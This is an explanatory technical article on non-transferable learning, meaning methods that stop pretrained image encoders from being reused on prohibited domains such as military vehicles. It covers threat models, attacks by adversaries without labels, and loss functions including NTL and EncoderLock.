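# Protecting pretrained encoders against unauthorised transfer when the attacker has only unlabelled target data

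## What an encoder is and why an owner would restrict it

A pretrained encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. A second, much smaller part, the head, turns the embedding into an answer, such as the word "dog". Companies spend heavily on training encoders, then publish them or sell access to them, and other people attach their own heads for purposes the company may never have considered. Since about 2021, researchers have worked on ways to prevent some of these uses. The owner alters the encoder so that its embeddings stay informative for a permitted kind of data but carry little usable information about a prohibited kind. Whether this protection works depends a good deal on what the attacker has. Often the attacker has plenty of pictures of the prohibited kind but no labels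 for them.

### Encoders, embeddings and heads

*Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to reuse image models, writes the encoder as a function $f$ and the head as a function $h$. The embedding of an image $x$ is $f(x)$, and the prediction is $h(f(x))$. Embeddings can be long. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) describes an encoder that Google offers through an online interface, which accepts text, images, video, audio and documents and returns 3,072 numbers by default. Any one of those numbers rarely means much, but the position of the whole list relative to other lists does, because a good encoder places pictures of similar things close together.

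The simplest head is linear. For each class, it multiplies every number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score. It then outputs the class with the highest score. With ten classes and an embedding of 3,072 numbers, the head has about 31,000 weights. The largest encoder in DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta, has 7 billion. Nearly all the learning and expense is in the encoder.

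This imbalance is why one encoder can serve many tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder trained on images without human labels, so its training didn't tie it to a particular task. According to Meta's release announcement, also titled *DINOv3* (2025), a linear model and a few annotated examples are enough to get solid results on tasks such as marking out the objects in a scene, and several heads can share a single pass of an image through the encoder. The World Resources Institute uses DINOv3 to detect tree loss in satellite images. Somebody who wants to recognise tanks could also build on the encoder with few annotated examples and a small model.

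### Three ways to reuse an encoder

Probing takes the least computation of the ways to adapt an encoder to a new task. The user freezes the encoder, runs each training picture through it, keeps the embeddings, and trains a new head on them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this linear probing when the head is linear. Training doesn't send an error signal back through the encoder, so a modest computer is enough. The user also doesn't need the encoder's weights, only an interface that takes in pictures and returns embeddings, which several companies sell.

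Prompting also leaves the encoder unchanged, but alters its input. In one form, the user learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border or an overlay, and adds it to every picture. In another, the user inserts a few learned vectors among the patches into which the network divides the picture. Xiao and colleagues report that these vectors typically amount to less than 0.5 per cent of the model's parameters. The resources needed for training don't fall in proportion, because working out how to change the prompt requires tracing the error back through the entire encoder. This means keeping the encoder's intermediate results in memory, where they usually take up the most space.

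Tracing errors back through an encoder requires its weights. Someone without them can still train a pixel prompt by nudging it in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, comparing the two losses, and stepping in the direction that gave the lower loss. This works through an interface but takes a great many queries.

Full fine-tuning trains the head and continues training every weight in the encoder, which lets the user reshape the features to fit the new task. The user needs access to the weights and enough memory to hold them, the intermediate results, the gradients and the optimiser's running records, all of which grow with the size of the encoder. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to beat linear probing on new examples that resemble the fine-tuning data, but can do worse on data that look very different, because it changes the features in some directions and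 leaves the others as they were.

Anyone who can fine-tune an encoder can also probe it, but probing doesn't require access to the weights. An owner who keeps the weights on a private server therefore prevents fine-tuning but not probing.

### Authorised, prohibited and admissible domains

Suppose an owner trains an encoder on everyday photographs of things like dogs, churches and petrol pumps, and a stranger gets hold of it and wants to sort pictures of military vehicles by type. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) works through this case and defines terms for it. The everyday photographs are the authorised domain, the data the owner built the encoder to serve, which many papers call the "source domain". The military vehicles are the prohibited domain, or "target domain", on which the owner wants the encoder to be of little use. All other data is admissible, meaning that people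 may use the encoder on it but the owner does not guarantee how well it will work.

Ding and colleagues chose ordinary vehicles, weapons from a computer game, and animals as their admissible domains. The first two share features with military vehicles. A delivery lorry has much in common with an army lorry, and a rifle has a barrel, as a tank does. An owner who degrades the encoder's performance on tanks may also degrade it on these domains, which would harm legitimate users such as people who sort delivery lorries. This damage matters because encoders are valued for working on things their makers did not plan for.

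Two domains can differ only in appearance, or in their labels as well. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey and benchmark of the field, mostly treats the first case, such as handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. The military example is the second case, because a head trained to recognise dogs and churches has no output for "tank". The difference matters a lot to an attacker without labels, who can use the old head to make a starting guess at every class in the digits case but gets no such help in the tank case.

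### What the owner wants to prevent, and what other protections do

An owner may restrict an encoder for financial reasons or to prevent harm. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Non-Transferable Learning* that a good model takes careful design, large amounts of data, long training on expensive machines and expert tuning. An owner who has paid for all that would like a say in which products other people build on it. As examples of harm, Ding and colleagues mention autonomous weapons and discriminatory judgements about people. Wang and colleagues give a milder case, a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to stop its use on teenagers.

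Whichever motive an owner has, no change to the encoder can stop an attacker with enough labelled data from training a model from scratch. Ding and colleagues therefore count an encoder as secure when probing it works no better for the attacker than training from scratch, provided that the encoder has lost very little performance on the authorised domain.

Owners already forbid such uses in their licences. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) prohibits activities covered by the US arms-traffic regulations and end uses banned by trade controls, including military use, espionage and the development of illegal weapons. But a licence stops only people who intend to follow it or fear a lawsuit, and once the weights are on someone else's machine, the owner cannot see what images are run through them.

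The technical alternative is for the owner to build the model so that it works only on certain data, which Wang and colleagues named applicability authorisation. Several better-known protections sound similar but serve different purposes.

To watermark a model, its owner hides a pattern in the weights or trains the model to respond unusually to a secret set of inputs. Finding that pattern or response in a suspected copy can help prove ownership. A fingerprint serves the same purpose but uses traits the model already has. Ownership is harder to prove for encoders because, as *Fingerprinting Pre-trained Encoders under Arbitrary Downstream Fine-Tuning via Adversarial Shifting* points out, a new user's fine-tuning can change both the embeddings and the set of labels that the proof relies on. Even a perfect proof of ownership comes only after someone has put the encoder to unauthorised use, such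 as classifying tanks.

Access keys control who may use a model. In some schemes the owner encrypts the weights with a secret key, and in others only a particular device can load them. Wang and colleagues object that a user with a valid key can apply the model to anything. If a key leaks, unauthorised users can do the same.

Defences against model stealing try to stop an outsider from obtaining a working copy. *ProDiF*, for example, stores altered versions of the most important weights in ordinary memory and keeps the true ones inside a protected area of the hardware. Ding and colleagues address misuse rather than theft, by a customer with legitimate access who sends in pictures of tanks and gets embeddings back.

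These categories overlap somewhat in the literature. Wang and colleagues use a single training method both to prove ownership, much as a watermark does, and to restrict use. Hong and colleagues describe a form of applicability authorisation in which the model works only on pictures that carry a secret patch, which is close to a key attached to the data.

### Why a head fails on new data, and how unlabelled data can repair it

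A model usually does worse on data that differ from its training data, even when the classes are the same. This difference is called domain shift. Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which reached 98 per cent accuracy on new pictures from that set. It reached 82 per cent on STL, another photograph set with mostly the same classes.

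In a simplified example, the embedding is a single number, and a head learns to tell tracked from wheeled vehicles using clean catalogue photographs. The encoder places tracked vehicles near +2 and wheeled ones near −2, so the head learns to output "tracked" for anything above zero. In photographs taken on a dusty road at dusk, the dust and poor light raise every embedding by three, which puts tracked vehicles near 5 and wheeled ones near 1. Both are above zero, so the head outputs "tracked" every time.

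The encoder still separates the two kinds. Someone with a few hundred unlabelled dusk pictures can plot their embeddings and see two clumps with a gap between them. If half the pictures are tracked and half are wheeled, the embeddings average 3. Subtracting 3 from every embedding returns the clumps to +2 and −2, where the old head works again.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and shifts are rarely this easy to correct, so users mostly rely on two more general tools. The first is the pseudo-label, a guess that the user treats as the true label. The user runs the old head on the unlabelled pictures, trains on its guesses (perhaps only those with a high score), and repeats. If the shift is mild and most guesses are right, the errors partly cancel out and the boundary tends to move into the gap between the clumps. But when the guesses are as bad as in the dusk example,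 where every picture gets the label "tracked", training on them only reinforces the model's error.

Clustering sorts embeddings into groups by closeness alone, so it does not need the old head. In the most common method, k-means, the user chooses the number of groups and places one centre point for each. The algorithm assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting groups have no names, but the old head can often supply them by majority vote. Where it can't, as at dusk or with a class it has no output for, a person has to label each group by looking at a picture or two from it, which amounts to a handful of labels.

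The two tools work well together because the attacker can use the clusters to correct the guesses and the guesses to name the clusters. Both require pictures of one class to lie near each other and apart from the rest, so an owner who only breaks the old head achieves little. If the owner moves the whole prohibited domain from 5 and 1 to 50 and 46, the head's answers become worthless, but the gap between the classes is still 4. To stop an attacker who has unlabelled pictures, the owner has to mix the classes together, so that tanks and lorries are scattered among each other and no boundary, old or new, separates them.

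Source-free domain adaptation is a family of methods that adapt a trained model to a new domain using only unlabelled data from that domain. Researchers developed these methods to make models work better on new domains. Wang and colleagues pursued the opposite aim with non-transferable learning, which trains a model to do well on the authorised domain and badly on the prohibited one. Their paper, a 2021 preprint, was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. The loss they used rewards errors on prohibited data and distance between the two domains' embeddings. Their method protected a complete classifier, meaning the encoder and head together. Ding and colleagues objected that an attacker can discard the head and train another, so they set out to protect the encoder alone. The conference version of their paper, *Probe-Me-Not* (2025), appeared at NDSS, a computer security symposium.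 Attackers without labels received attention later still. In February 2025 Hong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied whether non-transferable learning resists attacks that use only unlabelled target data, and they added six such attacks to their benchmark.

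## Stating the threat: who holds which data and what access

In this literature, "unlabelled" and "unsupervised" can mean either that the owner has no labels for the prohibited domain when protecting the encoder, or that the attacker has none when trying to use it. Researchers who call a protection unsupervised usually mean that the owner had no labels, and they may have tested it only against attackers who had labels.

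### The owner's labels and the attacker's labels

Ding and colleagues sort owners into three levels. A Level 1 owner has labelled pictures from the prohibited domain, such as photographs of military vehicles marked by type. A Level 2 owner has the pictures but no labels. A Level 3 owner has no pictures, only what Ding and colleagues call a theme, which can be a phrase such as "military vehicles", some keywords, or a few reference figures. Level 3 is probably the most common, since usage policies mostly describe what they forbid in words. Ding and colleagues propose a protection called EncoderLock, which has a version for each level.

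Ding and colleagues assume the same attacker throughout. The attacker can send images to the encoder and get embeddings back, knows nothing about its architecture or weights, and can build any kind of head. They give the attacker a small amount of prohibited data, typically 10 per cent of the dataset, and in a further test all of it. They describe this only as "data", but the attacker needs labels to train a classifier on it. Their experiments at Level 2, which they call "label-free", therefore show how well an owner without labels can hold off an attacker who has them.

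Hong and colleagues vary the attacker instead. Their benchmark, NTLBench, defines three threats:

- **Source-domain fine-tuning.** The attacker has a small labelled set from the authorised domain and no prohibited pictures, and continues training the model in the hope of wearing the restriction away.
- **Target-domain fine-tuning.** The attacker has labelled pictures from the prohibited domain and trains the model on them directly.
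- **Source-free domain adaptation.** The attacker has pictures from the prohibited domain without labels.

In all three cases the attacker holds the model's weights and has 10 per cent as much data as the training set. Hong and colleagues added the unlabelled case because they thought it more realistic than an attacker with plenty of labelled prohibited data. In February 2025 they wrote that nobody had studied attackers who lack labels. Protections for owners who lack labels already existed, and three of the eleven papers in their overview of the field describe methods that need no labels for the prohibited domain.

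However, all five protections they attacked use labels, so their unlabelled tests cover only an owner with labels and an attacker without them. Ding and colleagues tested every kind of owner, but only against an attacker with labels. Neither group tested the case where both lack labels, which would arise if the owner and the attacker had each collected tank photographs from the web.

An owner who is worried about attackers with labels and attackers without them has to test against both. Testing against the best possible attack with labels would be enough, because anyone with labelled pictures can ignore the labels. But researchers can only test the attacks they have, and two of the five protections in NTLBench were weakened more by adaptation without labels than by any of the labelled fine-tuning.

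A label-free attacker lacks labels only for the prohibited domain and may well have labelled data from the authorised domain, as a paying customer would.

### Where an attacker without labels finds supervision

An attacker without labels may still be able to train a probe. Training requires a target answer for every picture, but the answers don't have to come from a person who looked at the picture. Some can be wrong, as long as enough are right for the errors to average out.

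When the source and target domains share classes, as the digit datasets do, the attacker can most easily get labels for the target data from the classification head that came with the model. But these labels usually carry very little information if the model is protected. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* that protected models put most images from the prohibited domain into one or two classes.

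The attacker can try to improve on these answers with pseudo-labels or clustering, and the pictures don't have to cover every class. In *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't*, Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted unprotected models using pictures of only some classes, and the models also did well in the new domain on the omitted classes. If the same holds for protected models, an attacker could recover performance on a class without having any pictures of it, provided the original model was trained to recognise that class.

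An attacker can name ten clusters by looking at three pictures from each, 30 in total. This already gives them some labels, and they may have little reason to stop there. A person who can tell a tank from a rocket launcher could label several hundred pictures in an afternoon. They may not even need to, because Ding and colleagues took their military pictures from Kaggle, a website where anyone can download datasets. For a task like this one, an attacker has no labels only if they haven't yet made the effort to get them.

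A lack of labels hinders an attacker when labelling requires a specialist, as with medical scans, or when the image doesn't show the answer. For example, someone who wants to guess a private trait from photographs of faces can't label the photographs or name the clusters by looking at them, so the lack of labels protects the encoder much better here than in the tank case.

### Borrowing labels from a public model

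An attacker can also have another model do the labelling. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model: it has one encoder for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To label a photograph, the attacker writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a tank", and picks the class whose description lies closest to the photograph:

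$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(g(x),\, t(c)\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$, $t(c)$ is the embedding of the description of class $c$, and cos measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. The attacker needs only the class names.

Researchers already combine models that handle both images and text with source-free adaptation. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) uses CLIP as a guide, and DIFO, one of the six adaptation methods in NTLBench, relies on a frozen model of this kind. So the benchmark's attacker, who is supposed to have only unlabelled images, sometimes has a second model to use as well.

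The attack can work even if the borrowed labels are fairly poor. Suppose that a public model labels 1,000 vehicle pictures in ten classes and gets 70 per cent right, and that the owner's unprotected encoder sorts the same pictures into ten clean clusters of 100. In the tank cluster, about 70 pictures are labelled "tank", and the other 30 are spread over the nine wrong labels, about three each. The attacker can correct nearly all the training labels by giving every picture in a cluster that cluster's most common label. The real gain would be smaller, because clusters are seldom this clean and a model that mistakes troop carriers for tanks tends to do so consistently.

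If the owner has scrambled the embeddings so that each cluster contains a mix of classes, the vote achieves nothing. The attacker still has the 70 per cent from the public model, which the owner cannot reduce by changing the encoder.

Having only unlabelled data therefore limits the attacker much less than it seems to. An attacker who can name the classes can use a public model to get rough labels for every picture with little effort, at least when the model recognises those classes. Ding and colleagues compare the attacker's probe with a model trained from scratch on the same data, which makes sense when the attacker has labels. When the attacker has none, it is fairer to compare the probe with the best result that public models give on their own, and the protection succeeds if the protected encoder doesn't improve on that result.

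### What each kind of access allows

The attacker's options also depend on what the owner exposes. Ding and colleagues study an attacker who receives embeddings, Xiang and colleagues study one who receives predictions, and Hong and colleagues study one who has the weights.

| Access | What a label-free attacker can do | What a successful protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings through an interface | Cluster the embeddings and name the groups; train a new head on pseudo-labels or on labels from a public model | Mix the prohibited classes together, so that neither clusters nor new heads improve on public models |
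| Predictions through an interface | Use the answers as they are; alter the pictures until the model handles them like authorised ones | Keep answers on prohibited pictures close to guessing, even after the attacker alters the pictures |
| Open weights | Everything above; take embeddings from earlier layers; adapt all the weights to the unlabelled pictures | Keep the classes mixed in every useful layer and after adaptation, or make restoring them as expensive as training another encoder |

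An attacker who receives only predictions can't attach a new head to them, but can still change the input pictures. In an attack built by Xiang and colleagues, the attacker has unlabelled prohibited pictures and a small amount of authorised data, 1 per cent of the training set in their main experiments. The attacker trains a network to redraw each prohibited picture so that it resembles the authorised ones. A second network learns to tell redrawn pictures from real authorised ones, and the attacker trains the first to fool it. Another network turns each redrawn picture back into the original, which works only if the redrawing has kept the object recognisable. None of the attack's losses uses the authorised pictures' labels.

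Xiang and colleagues tried this on a model whose protection allowed CIFAR-10 photographs and blocked STL ones. Accuracy on STL rose from 9.0 to 64.7 per cent. The attack was much weaker when the allowed images were computer renderings and the blocked ones were photographs, a bigger change in appearance. Accuracy on the blocked images then reached at most 25.4 per cent.

The full attack also uses the model's scores for each class, adjusting the redrawn pictures until the model is about as confident on them as on authorised pictures. Without guidance from the model's outputs, the attack lost less than one percentage point on STL and about six when the two datasets swapped roles, so an owner gains little by hiding the scores and returning only the class name. An attacker could plausibly have some authorised data because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, legitimate customers have both the data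 and the access, and either can leak.

Redrawing works only when the model already has the right classes, so it does not help with the tanks. If the interface returns all the scores, the attacker could cluster them as a very short embedding, though ten scores usually hold less information than hundreds or thousands of features.

With open weights, the attacker can retrain the encoder, which is how most source-free adaptation works. They can also remove the last few layers and read embeddings from an earlier one, so scrambling only the final output may leave the classes intact one layer below. If someone finds a way around the protection, the owner can replace a model served through an interface but can't recall published weights.

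### Attackers with no pictures, and attackers who copy

An attacker with open weights may not need any real images. In data-free distillation, the attacker uses the original model, called the teacher, to train two new networks. A generator turns random noise into images, and a student learns to match the teacher's outputs on those images. The attacker alternates between training the generator to produce images on which the student and teacher disagree and training the student to agree with the teacher.

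Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, tried data-free distillation on protected teachers. At first the protection interfered. The teacher's outputs on prohibited data are so unlike its other outputs that they are a rich source of disagreement between teacher and student. The generator therefore drifted towards images resembling the prohibited domain, and the student learned the teacher's deliberately wrong answers. In one case, a teacher with 92.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced a student with 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing.

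Their remedy uses a side effect of the protective training, which pushes prohibited data far from the boundaries between classes. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a prohibited image therefore seldom alters the teacher's answer, but such a change easily alters it for an authorised image. The researchers tested every artificial image this way, then trained the student to copy the teacher on images where the answer changed and to disagree with it on the rest.

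The best student reached 51.6 per cent accuracy on the prohibited STL pictures, compared with 10.4 per cent for its teacher. Five other combinations of networks and distillation methods on the same pair of datasets gave between 31.5 and 42.3 per cent. The students lost a good deal of authorised accuracy, which fell from 90.8 to 66.2 per cent for the best one. They still recovered a large part of the blocked ability without a real picture from either domain. Like redrawing, though, this recovers only classes that the original model already knew.

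Copying an encoder is a separate problem. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who sends public pictures to an encoder's interface and trains a new encoder to return the same embeddings. Ding and colleagues leave this attack out of their threat model, but it could still undermine protection. An attacker who copies the encoder using only everyday photographs might get a version that has not learned to scramble the embeddings of restricted images, such as pictures of tanks.

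### A threat statement for the military-vehicle encoder

An owner can list these assumptions on one page before choosing a protection. The entries below are for a company that sells access to an encoder of everyday photographs and wants to prevent its use on images of military vehicles. The 2 per cent limit on lost authorised accuracy comes from Ding and colleagues.

| What the owner states | Entry for the example |
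|---|---|
| Authorised domain | Everyday photographs of things like dogs, churches and petrol pumps |
| Prohibited domain and task | Sorting photographs of military vehicles by type |
| Admissible domains to check for damage | Ordinary vehicles, weapons from a computer game, animals |
| Owner's prohibited data | 1,000 photographs without labels (Level 2) |
| Attacker's prohibited data | As many photographs as the web supplies, without labels |
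| Attacker's other help | Some authorised photographs, the names of the vehicle types, a public vision-language model, and an hour of somebody's time to name clusters |
| Access | Embeddings through an interface; the weights stay private |
| The protection succeeds if | The attacker sorts the vehicles no better than with public models alone, and authorised accuracy falls by less than 2 per cent |
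| Not covered | Copying the encoder through queries; theft of the weights |

Labelled pictures of military vehicles are easy to find, so this company would be wise to also run the same test with labels. If it later publishes the weights, the entry for access changes, and a protection that passed the test on frozen embeddings must also withstand attackers who can retrain the encoder.

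## Protecting an encoder with labelled examples of the prohibited domain

An owner who has labelled pictures from the prohibited domain can measure how well the encoder separates their classes, and so can train it to separate them badly. The company that sells an encoder of everyday photographs could do this if it paid someone to label its 1,000 pictures of military vehicles by type. Most published protections assume the owner has such labels. Some degrade the predictions of one particular head, while others degrade the embeddings that every head depends on.

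### The basic objective

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. The simplest protection subtracts the loss on prohibited pictures, so that training pushes it up. In the notation used so far, with $f$ for the encoder and $h$ for the head, the objective that Hong and colleagues give as the common core of the field is

$$\min_{f,h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(f(x_s)), y_s)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(f(x_t)), y_t)\big]$$

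Here $x_s$ and $y_s$ are an authorised picture and its label, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are a prohibited picture and its label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much performance on the authorised domain the owner will give up to make the encoder fail on the prohibited domain.

The subtracted loss has no upper bound, so training can keep lowering the total by increasing this loss, even while accuracy on the authorised domain collapses. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If that probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the loss doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, although the network was already wrong. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) trace the instability to the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores. This gradient is the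 predicted probability minus the true one, so it is largest when the network is most wrong. Training to increase the loss therefore takes larger steps as it proceeds, whereas normal training takes smaller ones.

### The original NTL loss

Wang and colleagues dealt with this by capping the subtracted term. They also multiplied it by a measure of the distance between the two domains' embeddings:

$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis}), \qquad L_{dis} = \min(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{MMD})$$

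$L_S$ is the loss on authorised pictures. $L_A$ is the loss on the auxiliary domain, which is the prohibited domain when the owner has examples of it. Both losses are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true label. In the experiments, the scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are 0.1, and the caps $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are 1.0. Once the product reaches $\beta$, worse answers on prohibited pictures no longer lower the total, so training can reduce it further only by improving the answers on authorised ones.

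MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of embeddings lie as distributions. With $s$ and $s'$ for the embeddings of two random authorised pictures, and $t$ and $t'$ for two prohibited ones, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|s-s'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|s-t\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|t-t'\|^2}\big]$$

Each exponential equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and drops towards 0 as they move apart. So the middle term measures how much the domains overlap, and the outer terms measure how tightly each domain is packed. The MMD is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and its largest possible value is 2, when each domain has shrunk to a point and the two points are far apart.

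Wang and colleagues added this factor because they foresaw a weakness. A penalty on wrong answers alone might change only the head and leave the encoder's features much as they were, and then an attacker could repair the head with a few labelled pictures. They argue for the factor from information theory, treating the domain as a "nuisance", meaning something that affects how a picture looks without changing its class. Researchers usually want embeddings that ignore nuisances. Wang and colleagues want embeddings that carry as much information about the domain as possible, and they start from an inequality:

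$$I(z;x) - I(z;y\,|\,n) \ge I(z;n)$$

The information an embedding carries about a picture's domain can't exceed the information it carries about the picture minus the information it carries about the class once the domain is known. Training therefore raises the loss on prohibited data to lower the class information, which raises the limit on domain information. It also raises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the domains to increase the domain information itself.

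Wang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of the digits 0 to 9: MNIST (handwriting), USPS (scanned envelopes), SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST with busy backgrounds) and a synthetic set. Depending on which dataset was authorised, accuracy on the other four fell by an average of 78 to 82 per cent of its original value, while accuracy on the authorised dataset fell by 1.0 to 2.3 per cent. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a network trained on MNIST-M fell from 97.0 to 11.7 per cent on MNIST. They measured accuracy with the network's own head, so these results apply to a user who runs the model exactly as shipped. They also believed that source-free domain adaptation would fail against models trained this way, but later tests by Hong and colleagues contradicted this.

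### Why separating domains leaves the classes intact

A toy calculation shows how an encoder can do very well on this loss while hiding almost nothing. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the authorised domain has two classes at −1 and +1, and the head has its threshold at 0. The prohibited domain has the same two classes. Without protection, its pictures also land at −1 and +1, so the head classifies them all correctly. The owner then trains the encoder to place them at 9 and 11 instead.

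Both 9 and 11 are above the threshold, so the shipped head gives every prohibited picture the same label and scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing. If the head uses the standard logistic curve to turn the embedding into a probability, the average loss on prohibited pictures rises from 0.31 to 4.5. MMD, the other factor in the NTL term, rises from 0 to 1.02. Authorised accuracy is still perfect.

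An attacker with unlabelled pictures averages their embeddings and gets 10. Subtracting 10 puts the classes back at −1 and +1, and the old head classifies every picture correctly. The classes don't need to be equally common, because the average of any mixture of 9s and 11s lies between the two. The same repair worked on the photographs taken at dusk, though here the owner introduced the shift deliberately.

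Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a rising loss on prohibited data reduces the information the embedding carries about the class. In the toy example, the loss rose more than tenfold, but the embedding still determined the class exactly. An owner therefore can't rely on the theorem to judge what a new head could learn.

MMD does give the owner some incentive to mix the prohibited classes. Merging them at 10 would raise MMD from 1.02 to 1.51, because the prohibited domain would be more tightly packed. However, moving them to 9.9 and 10.1 would raise it nearly as much, to 1.49, and an attacker can undo that by subtracting 10 and multiplying by 10.

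DSO, another method in the survey by Hong and colleagues, trains the network to give each prohibited example a label one higher than the true one. A network that labels every prohibited 3 as a 4 has zero accuracy on those 3s, but it must recognise them to do so.

Real protected networks, like the toy, can move the prohibited domain away from the authorised one while keeping its classes grouped. Hong and colleagues, in their work on distillation, describe an NTL network as sending prohibited data to a distinct cluster far from the authorised data, in both its outputs and its intermediate features. Ding and colleagues plotted the embeddings of an NTL encoder that permitted MNIST-M and prohibited USPS, coloured by true digit. The two domains had separated, but images of the same prohibited digit still lay together. A new head can learn to separate such clusters wherever they are.

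### CUTI-domain and H-NTL

A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), objected to the MMD factor for other reasons in *Model Barrier*. The factor ignores classes, which they thought could blur the features of the authorised domain, and it compares averages, so it may miss outliers. Their method drops the factor and works only on outputs.

The compact un-transferable isolation domain (CUTI-domain) method divides the features a network extracts from a picture into content, such as the structure that makes a bicycle recognisable, and style, such as texture, brightness and background. It represents style by the mean and variance of each feature channel. During training, it scales and shifts the features of prohibited pictures after each of the network's five blocks, using statistics from authorised pictures. This creates an isolation domain with prohibited content and a style closer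 to that of authorised pictures. On even training passes, the loss is the authorised loss minus the loss on the isolation domain. On odd passes, it is the authorised loss minus the loss on the original prohibited pictures. A network that fails even on prohibited content in a nearly authorised style should work on a narrower range of data.

This loss does not directly separate or mix the embeddings of different classes, so an encoder can satisfy it by mapping distinct clusters to the wrong labels. In Ding and colleagues' plots, an encoder trained with CUTI-domain still produced embeddings of the prohibited domain that were clearly clustered by class.

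H-NTL, a 2024 method, also acts on outputs, but it gives the network a definite target. Hong and colleagues describe a preliminary model that separates each picture's content from its style. The protected network then learns to base its outputs on content for authorised pictures and on style for prohibited ones. If style is roughly independent of content, an output based on style reveals very little about what a picture shows. Because the network has a target, training lowers a loss on both domains and avoids the runaway growth of the basic objective. But the target applies only to the outputs, so an encoder could keep good content features for prohibited pictures even if the head doesn't use them.

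### EncoderLock with labels

Supervised EncoderLock, the version of Ding and colleagues' method for owners with labels, assumes that the attacker will discard the head. The owner starts with an existing encoder and one head for each domain, then repeatedly selects a few weights, changes them, and trains a new head to check whether the change worked.

To pick the weights, the owner runs a batch of pictures from each domain through the network and computes the gradient of each loss with respect to every weight. The score of a weight is

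$$\left|\frac{\nabla L_T}{\nabla L_S}\right|$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on the prohibited domain and $L_S$ the loss on the authorised one. A weight with gradients of 0.02 on tanks and 0.0001 on dogs scores 200. Another with gradients of 0.5 and 0.25 scores 2, although it affects tanks far more, because changing it would also hurt the recognition of dogs. The ratio can also be high for a weight that barely matters to either domain, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful change. The owner adds the 100 highest-scoring weights to a growing set and leaves the rest of the encoder alone.

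The owner then adjusts the weights in the set to minimise

$$L_{el} = L_S + \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L_S}{L_T}\right)$$

with $\alpha$ at 1,000. This log-ratio penalty replaces NTL's subtraction and its caps. Suppose that $L_S$ is 0.01. If the head does well on prohibited pictures, with an $L_T$ of 0.1, the penalty is 4.6. At 2.3, the loss of a head that spreads its bets evenly over ten classes, the penalty is 1.7. Raising $L_T$ all the way to 10 only brings it down to 0.7, and it can never go below zero. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the head useless, and little from making it confidently wrong. A lower authorised loss also reduces the penalty, so both terms protect authorised accuracy. Ding and colleagues designed it this way because the earlier penalties ignored $L_S$ and could overwhelm it when it was close to zero.

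A fixed prohibited head would bring back the weakness of NTL, since the encoder could learn to fool that head and no other. Ding and colleagues instead pose a contest between the encoder and the head:

$$\min_{\phi^*}\ \max_{\theta_T}\ L_{el}(\phi^*, \theta_S, \theta_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi^* - \phi\|_0 \le M$$

The original encoder weights are $\phi$, the altered ones are $\phi^*$, and $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ are the weights of the two heads. The head $\theta_T$ is trained to recognise prohibited pictures, which lowers $L_T$ and so raises $L_{el}$, while the encoder is trained to lower $L_{el}$. The expression with the subscript 0 is the number of changed weights, and $M$ is the limit on that number, by default 100 weights in each of up to 100 rounds. A small limit leaves most of the encoder unchanged, which is meant to keep it useful on admissible domains.

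In practice, after each update, the owner freezes the encoder, trains a prohibited head from a new random initialisation, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. They stop when accuracy falls below a chosen level or the budget runs out. If the encoder had moved two prohibited classes to 9 and 11, a fresh head would soon learn a threshold of 10 and classify every image correctly. The penalty would jump, and the next update would have to make the two classes overlap, because a fresh head can adapt to a shift of the whole domain.

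The extra heads make training slower. With ResNet-18, everyday photographs as the authorised domain and military vehicles as the prohibited one, the weight update took about 59 seconds per round and the head took another 53. Across all the configurations Ding and colleagues tried, training took 0.1 to 6 hours on a single graphics processor.

They tested the result on the same five kinds of digit by training new heads on the frozen encoder with 10 per cent of the prohibited training data. This is a harder test than running the encoder with the head it shipped with.

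| Network | Reported average fall on prohibited digits | Largest reported fall on authorised digits |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, an older convolutional network | 64 to 79 per cent | 3.53 per cent |
| ResNet-18, a newer and smaller one | 72 to 86 per cent | 1.65 per cent |

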